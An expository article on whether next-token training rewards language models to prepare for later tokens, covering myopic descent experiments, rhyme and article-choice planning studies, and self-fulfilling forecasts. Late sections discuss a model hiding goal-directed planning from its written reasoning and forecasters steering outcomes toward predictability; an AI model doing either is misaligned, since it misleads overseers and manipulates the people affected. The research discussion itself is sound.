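The last entry in each bracket is the present column, and the entries before it are the earlier columns. The myopia gap is the difference in total loss between the best model that meets this condition and the best model that doesn't have to. In the toy model with room for one toss, a myopic encoder passes *a* forward and has a total loss of 1.81 bits, while the best encoder passes *b* forward and has a loss of 1.00 bit, so the gap is 0.81 bits.

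That figure combines a 0.19-bit improvement on the present prediction with a 1.00-bit worsening on the later one. If the two changes nearly cancelled, the gap would be small even in a model that used much of its capacity for pre-caching. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the local myopia bonus. It is the amount by which a trained model's loss would fall if the present column were devoted entirely to its own prediction but could still read the states that the trained model had prepared in earlier columns. A large bonus would mean that preparation was taking a lot of capacity away from present predictions.

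### Blocking the gradient to past positions

Training a model without the off-diagonal terms gives an estimate of the gap. Wu and colleagues call this myopic descent, and each step is

θ ← θ − η Σᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓᵢ.

Later columns still read the earlier columns' states, but the program treats those states as fixed numbers when it calculates the gradient. In the example, the loss on "Paris" can train the column over "of" to find and use what the "Tower" column computed, but it cannot train the "Tower" column to produce that information.

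Wu and colleagues prove that myopic descent reaches a myopic solution under certain conditions. One is, roughly, that the present column's parameters affect the loss more strongly than those of earlier columns, which they consider plausible because earlier columns act only through attention. Another is that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. Real language models do not meet this second condition, so the proof supports the method only in an idealised case, and experiments are needed to find out how it behaves on real networks.

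The definition also differs slightly from what the experiments measure. Under the definition, a myopic model can prepare for later predictions if this doesn't make its current prediction worse. In the toy model with room for both tosses, an encoder that transmits both is therefore myopic, and the gap is zero. But myopic descent would not train the encoder to include b. Because the experiments compare what the two kinds of training produce, they could show a difference even where the defined gap is zero.

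### A task that needs preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested myopic descent on an artificial task in which preparation pays. At each of 64 positions, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the right answer is xₙ itself. When it is on, the right answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, but later columns may use it. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine per column in its first layer and add up the ten earlier sines in its second. If the first layer doesn't compute them in advance, the second has to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

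The loss in this table is the Huber loss, a measure of numerical error, divided by p to make tasks where the switch is rarely on easier to compare with the others.

| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

In the last row, where the switch is always on, myopic descent did no better than a model that always answered zero, which would have a loss of 1.26. In the first row, where p is 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that no later column will need a particular sine. Even so, ordinary training produced a model that prepared well enough to reach a loss of 0.096.

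Wu and colleagues also fitted linear formulas to recover the sines from the networks' internal numbers in each column. In the model with ordinary training, the first layer held the sine of the present number but not those of earlier numbers, and the second layer held information about the earlier sines as well, as we would expect if the model prepared for later predictions. The formulas could not have recovered the sine from the input alone, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation. The myopic model's internal numbers looked more like those of a model that crudely computes all the sines at the end.

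### Multiplication with extra zeros

The same study trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply whole numbers. Each digit was a separate token, and each number was written in reverse and padded with zeros, so 62 × 31 = 1922 would become "2 6 0 0 * 1 3 0 0 = 2 2 9 1 0 0 0 0". After training on 10 million examples with numbers of up to eight digits, the ordinary model multiplied more accurately than the myopic one.

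A second comparison isolates preparation more clearly. Wu and colleagues limited the numbers to five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information about the answer and are easy to predict, so their columns have spare capacity. The longer padding improved accuracy with ordinary training, as expected if the model uses those columns for intermediate work, but reduced accuracy with myopic descent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model gained nothing from the extra columns, while the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

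Both tasks show that off-diagonal gradients can train a transformer to prepare for later predictions. They are weaker evidence of how often ordinary writing requires such preparation, because Wu and colleagues designed the sine task to make it necessary and multiplication is unusually demanding.

### GPT-2 on ordinary text

In their natural-language experiments, Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture. They used 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, and cut each to 64 tokens. Besides the ordinary and myopic models, they trained two others. The locally myopic model read its past states from the trained ordinary model and had only to predict the present token. The bigram baseline received nothing from earlier columns, so it had to predict each token from only the one before it.

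| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| Bigram baseline | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, and the estimated local myopia bonus is only 0.02. Using earlier columns lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 compared with the baseline. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size rely mainly on breadcrumbs.

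The small bonus supports them, since it suggests that preparation takes little away from present predictions. But comparing the gap with the bigram baseline understates it, because almost any use of context beats that baseline by a wide margin. Improvements between real language models are usually much smaller. In the ordinary models that Monea and colleagues trained on different text, increasing the size from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.21. By that rough comparison, a gap of 0.12 is more than half the improvement from nearly tripling a model's size.

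The models' relative performance also changed along the passage, which the average doesn't show. Near the start, the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one because it could devote all its capacity to the current token. It soon fell behind because the ordinary model could use work its earlier columns had done for later predictions. Results limited to 64 tokens may therefore understate the gap in longer documents, where later columns have more earlier columns to draw on.

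### Larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. They take this as evidence that preparation matters more in larger models.

The experiment's design makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. The 10 million passages, again only 64 tokens long, were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so all the Pythia runs started from pretrained checkpoints. The "myopic" models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, with all its off-diagonal terms, before myopic descent began. The measured gap may be too small because these models kept some of the useful preparation they had learned, or too large, perhaps especially in the bigger models, because they had too little training to adjust to the new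 method.

Informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, add a little support for this trend. According to janus's post, researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, using the same data for all and tuning the training settings separately for each design. Myopia hurt performance only slightly at 117 million parameters, but more as the models grew. The post gives no figures, so the experiments can't show how quickly the effect grows with model size, and janus warns against treating them as strong evidence.

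As of October 2026, published figures for language models trained from scratch with myopic descent appear to cover nothing larger than the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Two papers from 2026 approach the question in other ways.

### Three sources of an apparently useless feature

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) used myopic training on much smaller models. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on 64-token extracts from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten random starting points was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training.

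This gap of 0.76 is about six times the one for GPT-2. The models, text and length of training all differed, so the comparison does not show that small models generally depend more on preparation. Rofin and colleagues also seem to have blocked gradients more strictly, which may account for part of the difference. In Wu and colleagues' method, later losses can still adjust the weights that turn an earlier column's state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after that step, so later losses cannot adjust those weights to make past information easy to find.

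Rofin and colleagues argue that myopic training does worse because some computations need two layers of attention, and the first may be useless for the present prediction. They built a task to test this. The first ten letters of a sequence are random, and the remaining letters come from whichever letters most often followed "A" among the first ten. A model can solve the task by marking each position right after an "A" in its first layer, then reading the marked positions in its second. The marks don't help predict the next letter while the letters are still random. Ordinary training produced this two-step method, but myopic training did not. If larger models rely more on such multi-step computations, that would help explain why the gap grew in the Pythia tests, although Rofin and colleagues did not test this.

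Parameter sharing, like pre-caching, can lead a column to compute something it doesn't need. All columns use the same parameters, so a computation that training strengthens at one position will often run at others. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. For example, in passages such as "the Eiffel Tower, Paris", the tower's location helps almost immediately. Training on those passages could teach the model to retrieve the location whenever "Tower" appears, including before "is". Finding the location in a trained model before it is needed therefore does not prove that an off-diagonal gradient put it there.

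Rofin and colleagues tried to measure the separate contributions of immediate prediction, pre-caching and sharing in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some pieces do not affect which moves are legal next, yet the trained model still represents them, though less accurately than the pieces that do. The researchers retraced the model's training and estimated how much each part of the gradient had contributed. For the irrelevant pieces, the effect of immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching had a positive effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale, and sharing appeared to have a larger one, from 2.93 to 9.91. These figures come from a single training run on a game, but they suggest that sharing can matter at least as much as pre-caching.

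The researchers could not retrace training in a large language model, so they removed individual features from the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and observed which predictions changed. Some features mostly affected the next token, and others mostly affected later ones. Features at both extremes were more often connected with code or the formal structure of text, which fits the idea that formal tasks need more preparation.

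Rofin and colleagues also fitted linear maps that predict tokens further ahead from a column's present state. The features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to these maps than the features that affected the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that a model's ability to predict several tokens ahead comes from breadcrumbs. The result does count against the idea that this ability must come from pre-caching, but it is a correlation across the features of one layer. It also covers only the information that a linear map can use, and later columns might be able to use pre-cached information in other forms.

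### Giving preparation its own column

If one column has to both predict the next token and prepare for later ones, separating these jobs should improve a model with limited capacity. Monea and colleagues tested this by adding a second column after every token. The first column reads the token and stays available to all later columns. The second makes the prediction, and only columns within the next 64 tokens can read it. They trained the models from scratch on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, with passages of up to 4,096 tokens.

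The new design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five model sizes, and the improvement grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Because an extra column also adds computation, Monea and colleagues included a control with the same amount of computation in which one column still did both jobs.

| Parameters | Total improvement over a standard transformer | Improvement in the control | Difference |
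|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 831 million | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.020 |

The last column best estimates the effect of separation itself, which stays at about 0.02 at every size. The total improvement grows with model size only because of the part that extra computation alone can provide. The experiment therefore supports the claim that prediction and preparation compete for capacity, but it does not show that the competition worsens in larger models. The main results come from one training run per model, although a check with three runs at 131 million parameters found the advantage over the control statistically significant.

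This doesn't contradict the growing gap in the Pythia tests. Myopic descent removes the reward for preparation, while the two-column design keeps the reward and gives preparation more room. Larger models could gain more from preparing than smaller ones do, yet lose about as much to competition between the two jobs. Monea and colleagues also found that the columns reserved for reading received relatively more gradient from later losses than ordinary columns did, at every distance up to 512 tokens. The other experiments used 64-token passages, so they could not have captured effects at the longer distances.

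### What myopic training could be used for

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything the model computes at a position would serve the immediate next token. Circuit sharing weakens this argument, since a myopic model can still compute things at one position that training rewarded only at another. In tests by Rofin and colleagues, features that were useless for the present prediction were weakest when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and sharing. They blocked sharing by using separate parameters for different parts of the sequence, which would make a large language model expensive to build.

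Myopic training would also do little to prevent steering, because the terms it removes only reward better preparation for later predictions. Blocking those terms would make the model's internal work simpler but its predictions less accurate, and the published experiments don't show how much accuracy today's largest models would lose.

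## Looking ahead to predict the next token

Predicting the next word sometimes requires predicting a later one. In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the word that follows, so a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" needs some idea of the noun to predict the article. Suppose writers continue with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The best prediction gives "an" a probability of 0.8. A model that predicted these nouns with the right probabilities would have an expected loss of 0.72 bits on the article, compared with 1.92 bits for a model that used only the 20% frequency of "an" in similar sentences about other jobs.

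Look-ahead of this kind lowers the loss on the present token, whereas pre-caching helps only with later ones. The diagonal terms of the gradient are enough to reward look-ahead, so myopic descent would reward it too. Look-ahead also differs from steering. In this example the noun is certain after "a" but not after "an", so a predictor that steered would give "a" extra probability to make the next token easier to predict. Training on existing text instead rewards matching the true frequencies of "a" and "an".

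In the chess example, the loss rewards looking ahead only as far as it helps predict the player's move, and that depends on who is playing. Suppose a player could capture a bishop but would lose her queen two moves later. If the model is predicting a game between grandmasters, it can work out the reply and infer that the capture is unlikely. If the players are beginners who rarely notice such traps, the capture may be the best prediction even though it is a bad move.

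Neural networks can learn to look ahead in chess. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Jenner and colleagues, who found that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one player's move. Leela learned to play chess rather than to predict text, so this finding does not show that pretraining on text produces lookahead.

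### Does looking ahead count as non-myopic?

The "a" or "an" case led to a dispute in an online discussion about testing language models for myopia. One participant took myopia to mean that a model represents only the next token. Such a model would choose between "a" and "an" by how common each is. He reported that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, predicted a different article depending on whether the coming noun was "tiger" or "orangutan", and concluded that GPT-3 was not myopic.

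The tests' designers disagreed. They define a model as myopic if it minimises only the loss on the next token, however much it has to work out about the future. A non-myopic model would accept a worse prediction now in return for better ones later, and the "orangutan" example does not require that trade-off.

Both sides were right under their own definitions. The example is evidence against cognitive myopia, but the test designers were asking about value myopia. Neither definition concerns consequence-blindness, so the example is not evidence of steering under either.

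The evidence from GPT-3 was also weak. The participant who offered it admitted that he had changed the wording between the two versions, so nearby words might have favoured one article even if the model wasn't anticipating a noun. Determining whether a model anticipates the noun requires looking inside it.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They wrote descriptions of 458 occupations and objects and checked whether each model predicted "a" or "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

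To find out how, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's internal activity as a set of features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and ideally each responds to one concept. In the example about financial records, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and they activated other features that made "an" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen then changed these features directly. Where a model had correctly predicted "an", setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it had failed to predict "an", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not. The effects were much weaker when they stopped the change from spreading through the model's other features, so the "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely largely through those other features.

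A model can work out a later word but fail to use it in time to choose an earlier one, as a similar test with "is" and "are" shows. When asked how many dogs remain after four of five leave, small models worked out the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing their loss, because each kind of planning needs its own mechanism.

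### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming tests lookahead over a longer span because the rhyming word comes at the end of the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

As Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the plan?* (2026), the Anthropic researchers found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its end. Inserting a feature for "green" made the model use that word even though it didn't rhyme.

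The Haiku study found two kinds of planning that later researchers try to measure separately. In forward planning, part of the model's internal state causes a particular later word or rhyme. In backward planning, that part also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word or rhyme. Maar and colleagues point out that the study rested on a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

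### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They took ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and collected 105 opening lines for each. For each pair of groups, they calculated the average difference between a model's internal states at the end of lines from one group and at the end of lines from the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the state at a single token should then switch the rhyme. (Researchers call this "activation steering", which is unrelated to steering as a training incentive.)

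Changing the state at the last word of the first line made nearly all the models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. The exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly anyway. This result alone is weak evidence of planning, because the change may make the model treat "wing" as though it ended in "-ight". The model could then write most of the second line without a plan and look back at the altered word when it reaches the rhyme.

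Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to supply a final word again. With no first line to rhyme with, a model should return to the original rhyme more often than chance only if the rest of the second line led up to it. Every model did so, and lines written after the intervention led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

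This is better evidence, although part of the effect could come from subject matter. Lines that rhyme with "rain" are probably more often about weather, and a second line about weather makes "rain" more likely even without planning. Averaging over many opening lines may not remove this influence, because the words in a rhyme group have meanings as well as sounds.

In a second task, which did not involve rhyme, Maar and colleagues asked questions whose answers were nouns and changed the model's state at the question mark to favour a different noun. All 23 models also shifted between "a" and "an" to suit the new answer. Based on both tasks, they call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

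### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores information about the rhyme. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. First they trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict the rhyming word from the model's internal state at one position. In the larger models, probes worked much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Google's Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

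A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the models used it, Ma and Rui ran each one on pairs of opening lines that ended in different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the internal state at one position from one run into the other. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other line's rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the state at every layer.

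| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The first column of results is unsurprising because the paired lines differ only in their last word, so copying that word's state at every layer amounts to changing the word in the prompt. The second column shows that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In that model, five attention heads, the units that carry information between token positions, accounted for most of the transfer. The other models contained information about the rhyme at the line break but still used the last word itself.

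The two papers' measurements largely agree, although their titles and conclusions suggest a conflict. Maar and colleagues also found that changing the last word worked across their models, while changing the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. "Universal" refers to the rhyme's influence on the second line, regardless of where the information is located. Ma and Rui's stricter test requires the information to have moved to the line break and to be used there.

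That stricter test does not show when a model chooses its rhyming word. A state at the line break could record that the last line ended in "-ight" before the model has chosen "night" or "light". Conversely, a model could use the sound of the last word to prepare a rhyme without first copying that sound to the line break. Ma and Rui's test also measured only whether the final rhyme changed, not whether the middle of the line adapted. It used just five pairs of lines, and its prompts already included the opening words of the second line.

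### Signs of improvisation

Hanna and Ameisen also examined couplets, and found forward planning but little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features in Qwen-3 14B produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. But when they kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, the model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the altered second line than after the original one. The model usually seemed to begin the line with little preparation and retrieve the rhyme near the end.

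Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of model family does not explain the disagreement, but a difference between the tests might. Hanna and Ameisen continued to push the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the final word, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving only the earlier words to suggest a rhyme. Their test should therefore be better at detecting weak preparation, but subject matter is also more likely to affect its results.

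Some preparation does appear over shorter distances. In a few of Qwen-3 14B's couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the model sometimes added a fitting phrase. But even the 14-billion-parameter model produced the word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording in only about 10% of cases.

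Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to a further-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no feature that both represented the rhyme early and changed the words leading to it. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. They call this improvisation. One couplet is weak evidence about how the model writes poetry in general, but it shows that a model can produce a good rhyme without planning it.

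The same model did plan in some programming tasks. For example, when it wrote a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, a feature for a later "2" was already active at the opening bracket. Suppressing that feature made the model switch to a different, incorrect method. Nainani and colleagues could classify 24 of 60 tasks the model had solved, and they found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11.

### How far ahead models look

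The evidence suggests that models look only a short way ahead in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in text from a large general collection, and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequency.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's internal states into short codes, then measures how much information these codes contain about later text. In tests on an artificial grammar, path-finding and ordinary text, how far ahead this information extended depended on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not go on to produce. We would expect this from a predictor, which has to divide its probability among several possible continuations.

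*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. One of its 12 tasks asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts. Yet after the model had counted all but the last digit, a probe gave the right answer a probability of only 0.51. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in a model trained for these tasks and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B.

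On questions that required knowledge more than calculation, the probes could often detect an answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan, because these early answers were usually less accurate than the ones the model gave when asked to answer immediately. In the specially trained model, the probes' top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for later tokens.

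Probes may miss plans stored in a form they cannot read, so a failed probe does not prove there is no plan. A successful probe can also make a model seem to plan more than it does. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an earlier experiment in which probes predicted which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes worked fairly well on some models. But when the researchers replaced the entire internal state at the end of the prompt with one that had led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

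### A path that teacher forcing hides

Training can reward look-ahead but fail to teach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan studied this with star-shaped maps, in which several arms lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and a destination at the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out which arm leads to the destination. After that, each point has only one onward connection.

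Teacher forcing gives a model the true earlier steps, so after the first step it can look up the previous point and copy the one connected to it. With five arms, a model that learned this shortcut and guessed the first step would have a loss of 2.32 bits on that step and almost none on the others. When it generated a path by itself, it would choose the wrong arm four times out of five and follow it to the end.

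A model that planned the route would avoid the 2.32 bits of loss, so training still rewards planning. But a single hard step may give too little gradient signal for the model to learn to plan, so a model could lack the ability even though training rewards it.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, notes that the task is easy for a model that can look ahead to the end of the arm. It also describes an attempt to remove the shortcut by withholding the earlier steps during training. The attempt worked only some of the time, but it supported the view that teacher forcing was part of the problem.

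### Which models the evidence comes from

Many of these experiments used models trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. Such training may reward whole answers, which could encourage planning independently of next-token prediction. Base models, which have had little or no training beyond pretraining, therefore provide cleaner evidence of whether next-token prediction itself encourages planning.

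| Study | Models with further training | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | None |
| Maar and colleagues | All families tested | All families tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, all experiments | Qwen-3, choice of article and verb only |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, couplet and code | Gemma-2-2B, code only |
| Xu and colleagues | Both models tested | None |

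Ma and Rui do not state which versions they used.

Results from base models show that pretraining alone can produce look-ahead. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models too, though the signs were generally weaker. Among Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions chose "an" correctly more often than the versions with further training. The base versions did worse on "is" and "are", which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to the emphasis on mathematics in later training.

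Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned. This comparison exaggerates the tuned version's advantage because they chose tasks it had solved. The base model's features are more informative. On the tetrahedral numbers task, the base model planned for the right "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign produced the right answer.

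### Why preparing a rhyme need not be steering

Human poets decide how a line will end and then choose words that lead to it. A model trained on their poems has to predict the results, so the rhyme experiments can make it seem as though the model is choosing words to bring about an ending.

Suppose that, after the line about the carrot, 60% of poets intend to end with "rabbit" and 40% with "habit". At some point in the next line, "like" is the next word in half of the "rabbit" lines and 5% of the "habit" lines. The best prediction for "like" is then

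0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32.

A model that represents both possible endings can calculate the probability of the next word. If a researcher suppresses "rabbit", the probability of "like" falls to 5% and the rest of the line changes too, much as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the program draws "like", the probability that the line ends with "rabbit" rises from 60% to about 94%. The finished line will look planned, even though the model only predicted what a poet would write next.

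To detect steering, researchers would need to find out whether the model departs from the poets' frequencies in order to affect later text. For example, if "rabbit" lines were easier to predict than "habit" lines, a model that steered towards predictable text might give "like" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.32. Researchers would also have to rule out ordinary prediction errors, perhaps by checking whether, across many cases, the departures consistently favoured easier continuations. The rhyme experiments don't test for steering, because they measure whether an internal state changes the later text.

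Look-ahead may still matter for safety, because a model that acquired a goal in some other way could use it to pursue that goal. Hanna and Ameisen note that planning inside the network could let a model work towards an aim without revealing it in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but planning increased with size. The largest current models may look much further ahead.

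## When predictions change the data they are scored on

The argument that pretraining does not reward steering depends on predictions being unable to change the text, so it does not cover published forecasts that affect the outcomes they are scored on, such as the share-price forecast described earlier. The LessWrong topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a forecast self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance of the event, and self-refuting if making it lowers that chance. Whether training rewards a forecaster for making events easier to predict depends on how training uses the outcomes.

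### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", published in October 2019, the makers of a prediction machine argue about what it will learn to do. An intern points out that several answers to a question might each come true if the machine announced them. A forecast that is correct given its own effect on the outcome is called a fixed point. When there are several fixed points, whatever determines which one the machine announces also determines what happens. If training keeps strategies that have predicted well, it may keep strategies that cause the events they predict.

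The story's economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit by knowing something the price does not yet reflect. A trader can also profit by betting on a surprising event and then causing it. Similarly, strategies competing inside the machine might do best by making the world harder for their rivals to predict.

The mathematician in the story replies that, after each event, ordinary learning moves the machine's forecasts closer to what happened, rather than searching for answers that would come true. The forecasts can reach a fixed point, but they can also cycle or wander without settling. Demski compares this with fashion. Business neckties lasted a long time because everyone knew that everyone wore them, while other trends lose their appeal as they become popular. He was very uncertain about all of this, and partly meant the ending to show that none of the characters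 had got it right.

A learner can also reach a fixed point without searching for one. Suppose someone often asks a model what they will do next and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the model learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts reinforce that pattern. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a 2019 forum post by John Maxwell, describes a hypothetical case in which operators repeatedly ask the same question and the model takes account of its previous answer, until the answers stop changing. Maxwell adds that this does not require self-awareness, because two models that each learned only of the other's forecasts could do the same.

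### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that data:

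PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ affects this average in two ways, because it changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when both effects count. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it has itself produced. A stable θ* therefore

minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*).

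This comparison holds the data fixed at D(θ*) while θ varies, so a model gets no credit for the different data it would have produced. Retraining a stable model on the data it produces returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under this condition, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

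When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the event never happens if the forecast is at least one half and always happens if it is lower, as if drivers avoided a road whenever a jam seemed likely. Retraining from a forecast of 1 gives 0, then 1, then 0 again, and every forecast is completely wrong. The forecast that minimizes squared error is exactly one half, with a loss of 0.25. It is still inaccurate, because announcing it guarantees there will be no jam.

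### A forecast that raises its own odds

Suppose that forecasting a sold-out concert persuades more people to buy tickets. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the concert sells out with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A developer starts with a forecast of 0.9 for the probability that a concert sells out, watches how often concerts do sell out, retrains the forecaster on the results and repeats. With enough concerts in each round, the new forecast equals the sellout frequency that the old one produced. The losses below are in nats, meaning they are computed with the natural logarithm.

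| Forecast | Frequency of sold-out concerts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.677 |
| 0.740 | 0.644 | 0.673 |
| 0.644 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| 0.586 | 0.552 | 0.690 |
| 0.500 (limit of retraining) | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Each round of retraining shrinks the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 40%. The forecast therefore approaches 0.5, the only fixed point, even though the loss rises from the second round on. The loss can rise because each update compares possible forecasts on concerts that have already taken place, so a higher forecast gets no credit for the extra tickets it would have sold.

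Now consider a learner that does receive this credit. It minimises

−f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p),

and the slope of this expression with respect to p is

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − 0.6 ln(p/(1 − p)).

The fraction comes from inaccuracy on the existing data, and it is the only term ordinary training uses. The logarithmic term comes from the forecast's effect on how often concerts sell out. At a forecast of 0.6, the fraction is 0.17 and the logarithmic term contributes −0.24, so ordinary training would lower the forecast, while a learner that counted both terms would raise it.

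The two terms balance at a forecast of about 0.835, where 70% of concerts sell out and the loss is 0.665. This forecast is too high by 0.13, which adds 0.055 nats to the loss, but the entropy of the outcome has fallen by more than that, from 0.693 to 0.610. A forecast of 0.165 has the same loss, with 30% of concerts selling out. The credit rewards the learner for making the outcome predictable, whether that means more sell-outs or fewer. The accurate forecast of 0.5 has a higher loss than any forecast close to it.

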